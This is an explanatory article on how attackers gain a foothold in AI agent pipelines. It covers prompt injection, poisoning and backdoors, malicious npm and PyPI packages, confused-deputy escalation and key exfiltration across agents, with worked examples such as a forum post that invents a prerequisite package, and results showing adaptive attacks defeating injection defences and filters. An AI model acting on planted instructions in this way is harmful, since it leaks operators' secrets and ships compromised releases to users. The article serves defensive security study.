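# How attackers gain a foothold in one AI agent, and when one foothold is enough

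## What an agent pipeline is and where an attacker can enter it

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so the model's output can change files, run commands and send messages. In a multi-agent pipeline, several agents with different roles and tools pass messages and results to one another to finish one task. Every agent reads text from outside, runs on a model trained on other people's data, and depends on third-party software. An attacker who gets in through any of these has a foothold, meaning influence over what one agent does, and can use it to attempt further steps.

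Chu (2026) says in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that one compromised sub-agent can compromise "the entire orchestration network from a single point of entry". Whether that is right depends a good deal on how the attacker got in and what the agent has permission to do.

### Agents, tools and context windows

People used the word "agent" loosely for years, and some still do. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, says an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". OpenAI's DevDay press pack defined it more vaguely as "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user". Willison's definition is more useful for security because it shows where text turns into action.

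A tool is a function that the model can ask to use, such as reading a file, fetching a web page, running a shell command or sending a message. The model cannot do any of this itself. It writes a request, and the program around it, usually called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Whatever a tool returns therefore becomes input to the model's next decision. This repeats until the task is done or some limit stops the loop. Because tool requests go through the harness, it is a natural place to check what an agent does.

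All of that input sits in the context window, the single sequence of text that a model reads before it answers. Anthropic lists its contents as system instructions, tools, external data and message history. The window fills as the loop runs, and after twenty turns the operator's rules may share it with a stranger's web page, a log file and four error messages. Developers label the parts and train models to give some of them more weight, but the model still reads instructions and data as one sequence, so it can treat a sentence in the web page as an instruction.

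In a pipeline, one agent often acts as an orchestrator that splits the task, decides which agent acts next and combines the results. *Common Strategies for Context Management*, a guide to building agents, describes a typical arrangement in which each subagent has its own context window and returns a condensed summary, usually of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Text that an attacker plants in one agent's window can then influence the next agent only if the summary repeats it or if it changes what the first agent writes in the summary. Other systems have no central orchestrator, and their agents call one another directly through a shared protocol.

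### A pipeline that maintains software

Suppose a company publishes an open-source JavaScript library, with some Python tooling around it, and uses agents for most of its maintenance. A triage agent reads bug reports, which anyone on the internet can file, and turns the credible ones into tasks. A coding agent with shell access to a build machine takes a task, writes a fix and installs any packages the fix needs. A review agent reads the proposed change and the test results, then approves or rejects the change. A release agent publishes the approved version and holds the credential to do so. An orchestrator passes work between the agents.

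The company is fictional, but its pipeline is built from ordinary parts. The survey *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses much the same parts in its reference design: a planner, an orchestrator, tools, stored context and messages between agents.

An attacker would most like to control the release agent, because a bad release reaches everyone who installs the library. But outsiders can most easily reach the triage agent, which can do almost nothing. Most of the argument about footholds is about how hard it is to get from the triage agent to the release agent.

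The release agent's credential is changing. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, a long-lived token can still publish a package without a human present if its owner has set it to bypass two-factor authentication. GitHub, which runs npm, expects to end this around January 2027, according to *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). After that, such a token will only be able to stage a release for a person to approve. Automated publishing can instead move to "trusted publishing", where the registry accepts short-lived proof of identity from the build service, which removes a secret that an attacker could steal. But the release agent would still have the authority to publish, and an outsider who tricked it into using that authority would make it what security engineers call a confused deputy.

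### Text read at run time, and data absorbed in training

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places where a model will read it and follow it as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives through a document, a web page, a message or a tool's output. In the example, a hostile bug report is the obvious case, but the coding agent also reads documentation, web pages and the README files of packages. The review agent reads code comments that somebody else wrote, and every agent reads messages from the others.

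Jailbreaking differs from indirect injection, though the techniques overlap. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to break its own rules. In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim, as when maintainers ask an agent to triage bug reports and a stranger's report contains instructions to do something else. Papers use the terms inconsistently. Dehghantanha files jailbreaks under "direct prompt injection", and *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same phrase for hostile prompts typed straight into a chatbot. The practical test is whom the agent works for. A bug reporter types the text personally, but the triage agent works for the maintainers, so the report is data and any instruction in it is an injection.

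Training-data poisoning happens long before the pipeline runs. The attacker inserts examples into the data a model learns from, either the huge body of text used for its original training or the much smaller set a company uses to fine-tune it (train it further for a particular job). The aim is often a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker might also tamper with the finished model file, which Dehghantanha treats as a supply-chain attack.

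It is hard to say where poisoning enters the pipeline, because if all the agents run on one poisoned model, they all carry its backdoor. The backdoor would only affect an agent whose input contains the trigger, so someone still has to deliver the trigger, perhaps in a bug report.

### Packages, and how their code comes to run

The remaining way in is through software. A package is a bundle of code that someone publishes on a registry for others to install. JavaScript's registry and installer are both called npm, while Python's are called PyPI and pip. If the coding agent adds package B to the library, B is a direct dependency. If B needs package C, C is installed too, as a transitive dependency that nobody on the project chose. In npm's own example, a project that depends on B but has no lockfile cannot refuse a new version of C when B itself has not changed.

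This happens because npm, by default, records a range of acceptable versions when a developer installs a package. A version number such as 1.3.15 has three parts, for breaking changes, new features and bug fixes. For that version, npm records the range ^1.3.15, which accepts any later version below 2.0.0. Bug fixes are then installed automatically, and so is an attacker's release if its number falls within the range.

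A lockfile fixes the versions that a range leaves open. It records the exact tree of packages, with a hash (a fingerprint of the contents) for each, so that later installs reproduce the same tree even if newer versions have come out since, as npm's *package-lock.json* explains. pip's *Secure installs* describes a comparable mode, off by default, that requires a hash for every dependency, including transitive ones.

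Lockfiles work less well for an agent pipeline than for a cautious human team. npm rewrites the lockfile whenever an operation changes the installed dependencies, and changing dependencies is part of the coding agent's job. The hash in a lockfile also proves only that a file matches the one recorded. If the bad version was already out when the agent wrote the lockfile, later installs will reproduce it exactly.

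An install script is code that the package manager runs automatically while installing a package, typically to compile something. Until version 12 came out in July 2026, npm ran these scripts for every package in the tree, direct or transitive, although only a "vanishingly small number" of packages need them, according to *npm's defaults are bad* (2026). Version 12 turned them off. A developer now approves the packages that may run scripts, and npm writes the list into the project's package.json file, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). This is an improvement, but in the example, package.json sits in the repository that the coding agent edits. Unless the operator puts the list out of the agent's reach, an agent under an attacker's influence could approve the script itself.

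Even a perfect block on install scripts would leave attackers other chances to run code. A program has to import a package to use it, and importing runs the package's code. NodeSource's *npm v12 Blocks Install Scripts. So Why Aren't You Safe Yet?* explains this gap, and attackers have used it. The hijacked packages in Microsoft's *Unpacking AsyncAPI npm supply chain compromise import time payload delivery* (2026) had no install scripts and ran their malicious code on import.

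Python offers more openings. Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* counts four. Building a package from source runs code at install time, and importing the package also runs code. A package can also install two kinds of startup file, which run every time Python starts, even if nobody uses the package. Installing a "wheel", a pre-built archive, avoids the build step, but a wheel can still contain startup files.

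An attacker can get code into the dependency tree by publishing a malicious package or by taking over someone else's package. Publishing one is easy, since anyone can open a registry account and choose a name, but the attacker still has to get somebody to install it. A lookalike name catches typing errors. The attacker can also register a name that a language model made up while writing code, so that the next agent that trusts the suggestion installs the attacker's package. In dependency confusion, the attacker copies the name of a company's internal package onto the public registry and hopes that the installer fetches the wrong one. Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion profile developer environments* (2026) describes this kind of attack. Alternatively, the package can claim to do something people want.

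A compromised dependency is a legitimate component, already trusted and in use, whose new version or source an attacker has taken over. The attacker has to capture a maintainer's account, a publishing token or a project's automated release process, but doesn't have to attract users. The component already has them, and projects whose version ranges accept the new release can install it automatically. An attack can combine categories. Whoever hijacked the JavaScript library axios made the bad release depend on a new package of their own.

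### Influencing a model and executing code

Planted text and poisoned training data act on the model. The attacker needs the model to write a particular request, which it may not do, and the request must then pass any checks the harness applies. If it passes, the attacker can do only what the agent's tools can do.

Package code bypasses the model. Once it runs, it has the system permissions of the process that started it. On the coding agent's machine, it can read every key, token and source file that the agent's account can read, and it can open network connections if the machine allows them. The model may have done nothing wrong, and training it to resist suspicious instructions would not have helped. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources, makes the same distinction. It counts two attacks that arrive in the same file as distinct when one needs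 a model to follow instructions and the other needs code to run.

| Route | What the attacker must control | When it takes effect | What the attacker gains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text (prompt injection) | Something the agent will read, such as a bug report or web page | When the model processes the text | Influence over the model's choices, within the reach of the agent's tools | Usually one session; longer if the agent saves the text to memory or a file |
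| Poisoned training data | Some of the examples the model learns from | After training; for a backdoor, when the trigger appears | Influence over the model's choices, in every agent that uses the model | Until the operator replaces the model or successfully retrains it |
| Malicious package | A registry account, and a name or promise that gets the package installed | At install, on import or, in Python, at any later start of the interpreter | Execution with the agent's own system permissions | Until someone removes the package and everything it left behind |
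| Compromised dependency | A trusted project's account, token or release process | Once an install or update brings in the bad version, at the same moments as a malicious package | Execution with the agent's own system permissions | As for a malicious package; caches and lockfiles can bring the bad version back |

The timing column matters for defence because a check at entry can miss an attack that acts later. Of the 57 prompt-injection attacks that Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued, 52 took effect as soon as the agent processed the content. All 19 backdoors waited for a trigger, which is partly true by definition. Attacks also differ in how long they last. Chu distinguishes those that last for one model call, for one session, or across sessions through stored memory from those that live in the model's weights or training data. Stolen credentials outlast all of these attacks if nobody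 changes them, so Microsoft's clean-up advice for the AsyncAPI case includes replacing credentials as well as deleting packages and rebuilding projects.

An attacker can also turn influence over a model into code execution. Dehghantanha gives the example of a user who asks a coding assistant to find and set up a popular Python project. The project's README contains an instruction for AI systems to download and run a file. The assistant has a shell, so if the model follows the instruction, the attacker's program runs. Execution can also lead to influence, because package code on the coding agent's machine can write sentences into a file that the review agent will later read.

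### What different kinds of evidence can show

An analyst can work from a pipeline's design, tracing who can write what, which agent reads it and which permissions each agent holds. This can establish that a path exists from a public bug report to a published release, but not how often an attack along that path would work.

Researchers build a pipeline, or part of one, attack it repeatedly and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. The unit matters because the same attack can have different rates per attempt, per task and per model. The number of runs matters too. Qiao and colleagues ran many of their prompts five times each, so a single success appears as 20% but is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. Stopping a fixed list of known attacks is also a much easier test than stopping adaptive attacks, which researchers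 revise in response to the defence.

Incident reports show that someone carried out an attack on a real target. They don't show how often such attacks succeed, because few people write up failed attacks and nobody can write up unnoticed ones. The reports have gaps even when investigators had logs. Microsoft could show that a vulnerable workflow ran before the AsyncAPI attacker pushed code, but not how the attacker obtained the credential.

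Counts of malicious packages give a sense of scale, but a scanner finds only what it can recognise, and a published package may never be installed. Counts of research papers are an even weaker guide to danger. Truong-Le and colleagues say that their frequencies describe the literature, not how common the attacks are. Chu's search mostly left out vendor advisories and talks at hacker conferences, where much of the practical evidence appears.

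Most evidence about poisoning comes from lab experiments and most evidence about malicious packages comes from real incidents, while prompt injection has both. It is therefore hard to tell why so few poisoning incidents are known. Perhaps hardly anyone has tried it, or perhaps a widely used model contains a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

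## Why one compromised agent can be enough: the argument from design

An outsider who files a bug report controls a little of what the triage agent reads and nothing else in the pipeline. The case for thinking that this could still lead to a bad release has four premises:

1. A model reads instructions and data in one sequence, and nothing enforces a boundary between them.
2. Agents act on the reports of other agents.
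3. Different agents hold different permissions, so an agent that lacks one can ask an agent that has it.
4. The attacker can choose the weakest entrance and try again after a failure.

The first premise holds for current language models in general. The other three depend on the pipeline's design, and an operator can weaken each of them, though this usually makes the agents less useful. The argument fits prompt injection best, since an attack through package code bypasses the model and so doesn't depend on the first premise.

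### The missing boundary, and the comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. A vulnerable website inserts a visitor's text directly into a command for its database. If the text contains part of a command, the database runs it. Programmers fix this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

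A database handles instructions and data differently, so a programmer can keep them apart. Language models have no equivalent separation, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. A model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Labelling outside text and training the model to rank instructions by their source both help, but Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, calls such ranking "a preference, not a partition". David C concludes that developers may never fully fix prompt injection and should assume that an attacker can make the model misuse any tool it has.

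In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) also object to the comparison with SQL injection because the potential damage differs. SQL injection works the same way every time, and its effects mostly stay inside the database. Prompt injection is less reliable, but a successful attack can reach anything the application has permission to access.

The usual reply is that the boundary doesn't have to be inside the model. Dehghantanha treats the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output ordinary software must check before anything runs. David C largely agrees, and repeats a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. A triage agent reading a stranger's bug report could then do only what the stranger could do. Both sides therefore agree that the model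 can't be relied on to keep instructions and data apart, and that software around it should limit the consequences.

They still have to decide how much usefulness to give up. The Record, a news site, reports that the rule's own proposer admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Less restrictive designs leave gaps. In one that Brodt and colleagues review, the system fixes its plan from the user's request before it reads anything untrusted. Planted text then cannot add a tool to the plan, but it can still change the inputs to the tools already there. If the plan includes installing a package, the attacker may be able to choose which package.

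### Agents that believe one another

A fooled triage agent does little harm until another agent acts on what it writes. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) calls the weakness implicit trust, meaning that an agent accepts a summary or instruction from another agent without checking whether the sender had the authority to give it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests this is to be expected because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them, and a message from another agent arrives as a prompt.

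*Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, includes an example in which a web page was disguised as a note of the user's preferences. The page contained an instruction to send any code found on a website to the code-executing agent without asking the user. The agent that read the page didn't need permission to run code, because it only had to pass the job along.

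This premise is weaker than the first. A summary can leave out the planted instruction, and the second agent can refuse to follow it, so only experiments can show how often an attack spreads. But an operator can't remove all trust between the agents. If the review agent had to assume that every test result was false, it would have to rerun all the tests, and the company might as well use one agent.

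### The confused deputy

The third premise is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977, when he worked with the systems of Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory. The compiler had permission to write files in that directory because it recorded usage statistics there. Users could name a file of their own to receive the compiler's debugging output.

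Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in that directory, so the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the directory it lived in, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy blames this rather than the code that wrote the output, which was correct when it was written. Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to choose between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

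Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains why an AI agent is a harder case. The agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt, its authority comes through a chain of people, agents and services, and the hostile request arrives inside a document or email. In the paper's worked example, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains a payment request, which the orchestrator passes to a finance agent without the user's read-only limit. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment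 service can verify who called it, but it can't detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) tried something similar in a working multi-agent system. A malicious search agent asked all the other agents for help unlocking the front door, and the smart-lock agent unlocked it. The researchers then found that text planted in search results could make a benign search agent send the same request.

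Making each agent act with the user's permissions instead of its own is an obvious fix, but it doesn't help when someone else wrote the instruction and the user has the permissions needed to carry it out. It does work for the case that *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses to define the problem, in which an employee who isn't allowed to see the salary database asks an agent that has access to it.

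The security firm AppOmni found such a case in ServiceNow's Now Assist, a business product whose agents can discover and recruit one another. According to Cyber Security News, the agents ran with the privileges of the user who started the interaction, not the person who planted the text. An attacker with few privileges could therefore plant an instruction and wait for an administrator to have an agent process it. AppOmni, which sells a monitoring product for these agents, says the attack worked even with protection features switched on. Its researcher told The Hacker News (2025) that the agents' behaviour was expected under certain default settings and was not a bug in the AI.

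### Stealing data through several agents

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. The third condition is easy to overlook, since an agent that can load an image from the web can put stolen data in the image's address. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such theft. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. He considers the ability to send information out the easiest of the three conditions to remove.

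The coding agent in the example fails the test by itself. It reads web pages, it can see the keys on its machine, and it needs a network connection to install packages. Suppose the company notices this and changes what each agent can do. The coding agent now works offline and reads only the tasks it receives. The triage agent reads public bug reports and posts public replies, but can't access anything private. Neither agent now has all three properties.

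The pipeline still does. An attacker files a report about a bug that supposedly appears only under certain settings, and asks what settings the build machine uses. The triage agent turns this into a task. The coding agent looks up the configuration, which includes a key, and copies the key into its summary. The triage agent then includes the key in its reply to the attacker.

*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a study of agents on supercomputers, describes the same problem across three agents. One writes a file, another reads protected data, and a third sends material to an outside model service that the operator has approved. Each step looks ordinary, so someone reviewing one agent's log at a time could miss the theft.

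Willison's test therefore has to cover every group of agents that can pass information to one another, including through shared files. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) proposes a way to enforce this. When an agent that has read sensitive data writes a file, the file inherits a "sensitive" label, and so does any agent that later reads the file. Software outside the model then blocks that agent from using the network. The paper's proof sketch covers only the channels that the software controls. If messages had carried labels as well as files, the software would have blocked the triage agent's reply. It would also have blocked every harmless reply based on the coding agent's work, unless an authorised step had cleared the material first.

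A pipeline that passes the test can still be attacked. An attacker can cause a bad release without extracting any private data, using only untrusted text and a route to the release agent's authority.

### Many entrances and many tries

In security, Willison says, "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will find the remaining 1%. Some made-up numbers show how this could work. Say five agents read outside text, and a planted instruction has a 2% chance of taking over each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker gets at least one foothold with probability

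1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%.

A foothold is only the start, so consider a path with three steps. The triage agent passes the instruction on 40% of the time, the coding agent then follows it 30% of the time, and the review agent then approves the result 30% of the time. The whole path succeeds in 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 3.6% of attempts. That sounds tolerable until the attacker files 50 bug reports. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

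1 − 0.964⁵⁰ = 84%.

Independence is a bad assumption here because agents that run on the same model share its weaknesses. In the extreme case, a given text fools either all five agents or none. The chance of at least one foothold is then 2%, which is lower than if the agents failed independently. But the chance of losing all five is also 2%, compared with about three in a billion under independence.

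The path has the same problem. Multiplying is correct if the 30% for the review agent is its failure rate on changes that have already fooled the coding agent. If somebody tested the review agent separately, the product could be far too low. With a fully shared weakness, the path would succeed 30% of the time instead of 3.6%. A review agent that runs on the same model as the coding agent may therefore protect the pipeline much less than one would expect from its test score. Brodt and colleagues raise the same worry about systems in which several agents must agree before one acts. Mixing models from different companies should help, though perhaps less than hoped, because researchers have found jailbreak strings that work on many models.

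Repeated attempts aren't independent either. Suppose 36% of attempts succeed against one pipeline in ten, and none succeed against the other nine. The average is still 3.6% per attempt, but an attacker who makes 50 attempts against a random pipeline has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who revises the text after each failure will do better than one who resends the same text.

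Defenders can also notice failed attempts. David C expects that attackers will have to refine their attacks, and recommends watching for failed tool calls as an early sign. Even a poor alarm can help a lot. In the 50-attempt example, if each failed attempt has a 5% chance of alerting someone who then closes the route, the attacker's chance of success falls from 84% to about 42%.

These calculations don't measure how often anyone attacks such a pipeline. The 84% chance is for 50 attempts, and an attacker may not make any.

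### How many steps an attack needs

Every extra step that an attacker must complete lowers the odds, so it matters which steps are necessary. Brodt and colleagues borrow the idea of a kill chain, which breaks an attack into stages so that defenders can look for places to stop it. They use the word "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware, and give it seven stages:

- initial access, when planted text enters the context window
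- privilege escalation, when a jailbreak gets the model to do what it would normally refuse
- reconnaissance, when the planted text gets the model to look for useful files, tools and agents
- persistence, when the text survives in memory or in stored documents
- command and control, when the attacker can send new instructions
- lateral movement, when the attack reaches other agents, applications or users
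- actions on the objective, such as stealing data or running code

An attacker can skip much of the list. Initial access may be enough if the attacker plants text requesting something the model would do anyway. This matters for the software pipeline, where installing a package and publishing a release are normal work. The attacker may never need a jailbreak, because none of the requests looks forbidden.

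Brodt and colleagues applied the scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The longest attack covered five of the seven stages. Lateral movement appeared in none of the three cases from 2023, three of the 12 from 2024 and eight of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. This rise could partly reflect what researchers found interesting to build, because the sample mixes laboratory demonstrations with real incidents and they chose prominent cases. They report at least 21 attacks with four or more stages in the abstract and at least 15 in the introduction, while their table adds up to 22. Any of these totals would show that people have built multi-stage attacks against real products.

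### When a foothold is not enough

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) presents the argument from the defender's side. A hidden backdoor can steal data only if the agent has access to a secret, the trigger appears, the agent has authority to act, the data has a permitted way out, and the attacker can receive the result. If any of these conditions is missing, the theft fails, even if a poisoned model has given the attacker a foothold in every agent at once.

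An operator can use the same logic to cut the path from a weak agent to a powerful one. Suppose the triage agent may pass on only a severity from one to five and a component name from a fixed list. A hostile report can still make a trivial bug look urgent, but its text can't reach the coding agent. The coding agent also loses the description of the bug, which would probably have been useful.

A second way to stop the attack is to add a check that doesn't depend on the attacker's text. Schneider (2026), in *From LLM to agentic AI*, suggests giving a separate model the user's original request and the agent's plan, and asking whether the plan contains anything unnecessary. This is better than asking the first agent whether it has been fooled. But the first agent wrote the plan, so the attacker may have influenced what the checker reads. A fixed rule that rejects any release with a new dependency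 doesn't have this weakness, as long as the agents can't edit the rule.

The operator can also enforce permissions outside the model. If the triage agent has no credential for publishing and no way to call the release agent, no wording can give it either. But this protection depends on how it is implemented. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that when somebody revokes a permission during a long task, the system has to interrupt agents already at work, so checking permissions once at the start isn't enough. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the documentation for one agent harness describes its sandbox, which restricts access to files and processes, as off by default.

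Giving agents separate permissions doesn't always make a pipeline safe either. *DelegateGuard* (2026) cites earlier work showing that access control alone may fail to stop leaks between agents. The stolen configuration key is one example. The coding agent was allowed to read the key, and the triage agent was allowed to post replies.

These measures help most when the attacker starts far from anything valuable. If the attacker gets into the release agent, perhaps through a hijacked package that it imports, there are no further steps for the measures to block, because the agent already has permission to publish. The users' only remaining protection is any approval the registry requires from someone else.

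## Experiments on injecting instructions into an agent's inputs

Published estimates of how often planted text takes over an agent range from 0% to nearly 100%. Most of the variation comes from differences in how hard the attacker tried, and much of the rest from differences in what the testers counted as one attack.

### One injection, step by step

Suppose the coding agent gets a task about an obscure error message. The attacker has seen the same message in the public bug tracker and posts an answer to it on a programming forum. Most of the answer is correct, but the attacker includes a sentence claiming that the fix only works after installing a helper package, which they published last week.

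The agent searches for the error message, the search tool returns the forum page, and the harness copies the page's text into the context window. The attack can fail at this stage if the search returns other pages or the tool cuts the page off before the planted sentence.

The model reads the forum page along with the operator's rules and the task. An order to drop the task and email someone the company's keys would look out of place, and developers train models to resist such orders, but a remark about a missing prerequisite looks like ordinary technical advice. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes inventing a prerequisite as a common technique. In one successful attack, the planted text presented the attacker's goal as an access check that the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task.

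If the model follows the advice, it requests to run the install command. The request doesn't show the source of the advice. Coding agents often install packages, so the harness runs the command unless a rule forbids it. The attacker's code then runs with the agent's permissions, and the installer's output goes back into the context window. The model continues the bug fix and may well finish it.

Researchers usually put the planted text where the agent is sure to read it and measure how often the agent does what the attacker wanted. The resulting success rates are too high for an attacker who posts on a forum, because the agent would first have to find the post. They are about right for an attacker who files a bug report, because a triage agent's job is to read bug reports.

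### Where the text gets in

An attacker can often inject instructions into a web agent's inputs just by posting a comment. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which researchers planted instructions in Reddit comments, advertisements and transparent page elements. Instructions hidden in images also work. Researchers have used text too faint for a person to notice, and pictures in which the words appear only after software shrinks the image.

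What an agent can notice depends on how it views a page. A computer-use agent sees only a screenshot, and it clicks at screen coordinates. A browser-use agent also gets the page's HTML, or at least a list of its buttons and links. The address a button leads to is in the HTML but not in the screenshot, so a defence that inspects only screenshots can't check where a click will lead.

Attackers can choose their victim by sending an email or sharing a document. When a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox, the agent will open whatever a stranger has sent, so the attacker needs no other way to get it to read the injected instructions.

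Any other tool output can also carry an injection, including log lines, search results and error messages. Models seem to handle these less well than hostile text typed straight into a chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for direct injection and higher ones for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. The difference is probably because agents have to act on much of what tools return. A model that ignored every instruction in a tool's output would be safe from this attack, but it would be bad at programming because it wouldn't, for example, install a library when an error message shows that one is missing.

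Tool descriptions are easier to overlook. Before an agent can use a tool, the harness must put a short description of it in the context window. The operator often writes this text, but under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, an outside server can supply it. Chu warns that a malicious server can look like any other provider to the agent while hiding instructions in its descriptions that get the agent to leak data. The model reads these descriptions even if it never calls the tool, so someone who checks only what tools return would miss the attack.

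Most injections end with the session, but some can persist in an agent's memory. Many agents save notes for later, and many also search a database of documents for passages that resemble the current question. Suppose a bug report causes the triage agent to note that a certain account belongs to a maintainer. Weeks later, the attacker files a second report from that account. This report may contain nothing that a filter checking each report on arrival would flag.

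Chu cites MINJA, an attack in which the attacker only sends the agent queries and the agent itself saves the harmful records. Its injection success rate of 98.2% measures only whether a record gets into memory. For the attack to work, a later session still has to retrieve the record, and the model has to act on it. Chu also found that none of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that last across sessions, so the usual injection scores provide little information about attacks through memory.

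### Early measurements and AgentDojo

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection as a research subject in *Not what you've signed up for*. They demonstrated the attack on real applications, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, but did not show how often it worked. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark *InjecAgent* and reported that an agent running on GPT-4 followed the planted instruction in 24% of cases. Both results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old and the attacks were simple.

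AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues released in 2024, became a standard test for defences. It gives an agent simulated services such as email, a chat workspace and a bank account. Each test pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to a different account. The attacker's text is in data that the agent must read to complete the user's task.

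When the run ends, ordinary code inspects the simulated services to check whether the agent completed the user's task and, separately, whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Researchers can then report the share of tasks completed without an attack, the share completed under attack, and the attack success rate.

The task scores are needed because an agent that never calls a tool would get a perfect security score. An agent can also complete its task while the attack succeeds. The coding agent in the forum example could fix the bug and install the attacker's package, and both would count as successes. A low attack success rate can also come from a weak model that follows the planted instruction but fails to carry it out.

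AgentDojo comes with a set of attacks. Researchers who run only those attacks learn how well a defence works against attacks its designers could have studied beforehand.

### Attackers who adapt

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published attacks on 12 defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to break it.

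Their automated attacks all run in a loop. A program proposes some texts, scores how close each comes to the goal, and uses the best to produce the next batch. In the search version, a language model rewrites the best candidates. In the reinforcement-learning version, the researchers also train the attacking model on its scores. They held a public contest too, with more than 500 participants.

Two of the defences work by changing the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, success rates were as low as 1%. Against the adaptive search, they were above 95% for both defences. Contestants produced another 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. (These are counts of successes,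 so they don't show which defence is stronger.)

The forum example suggests why repeating the user's request helps so little. The planted sentence is worded as a necessary step towards fulfilling the request, not as a competing instruction, so a model that gives the request more weight has more reason to take the step.

Training models to resist injections did no better. The success rate of attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive search. StruQ, which also relies on training, failed in every case tested. The attacks on these defences mostly imitated system-level instructions, which the models had learned to obey.

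Filters are separate models that flag suspicious text. Adaptive attacks evaded three of the four filters more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office policies, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many real policies.

MELON, probably the cleverest of the defences, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, the tool outputs must have caused them. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without any details of how it worked. When the attacking program was given those details, it soon found texts that told the model not to carry out the attack if it was only summarising, and success rose to 95%.

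Nasr and colleagues made the attacker's job easier by setting no tight limit on computing power and, for the filters, letting their program see the confidence score after each try. Their percentages also measure something different from the 1%. A fixed attack gets one chance at a task, whereas the search can fail many times and still count as a success if it eventually finds a text that works. The 95% is therefore not the chance that a stranger's first bug report would get through.

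But a real attacker has some of the same advantages. Anyone can download an open filter and practise against it, or rent the same model that the pipeline runs on. The triage agent's public replies also give the attacker some feedback. An attacker doesn't need an expensive search program either. On a subset of the tests, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants, taken together, succeeded every time.

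The base models are also from 2025 or earlier. The experiments show that these 12 defences added much less protection than their designers believed, but a newer model might resist the same attacks without any added defence.

More recent evidence on web agents supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues built 360 attack pages from ten websites, each with a pop-up that looks routine, such as a human-verification check, an expired session or a request to allow notifications. The button leads to a malicious download, a fake login page or a page that asks for permissions. The attacker knows how the defence works but has no access to its internals, and can revise the pop-up's wording and appearance over at most ten rounds.

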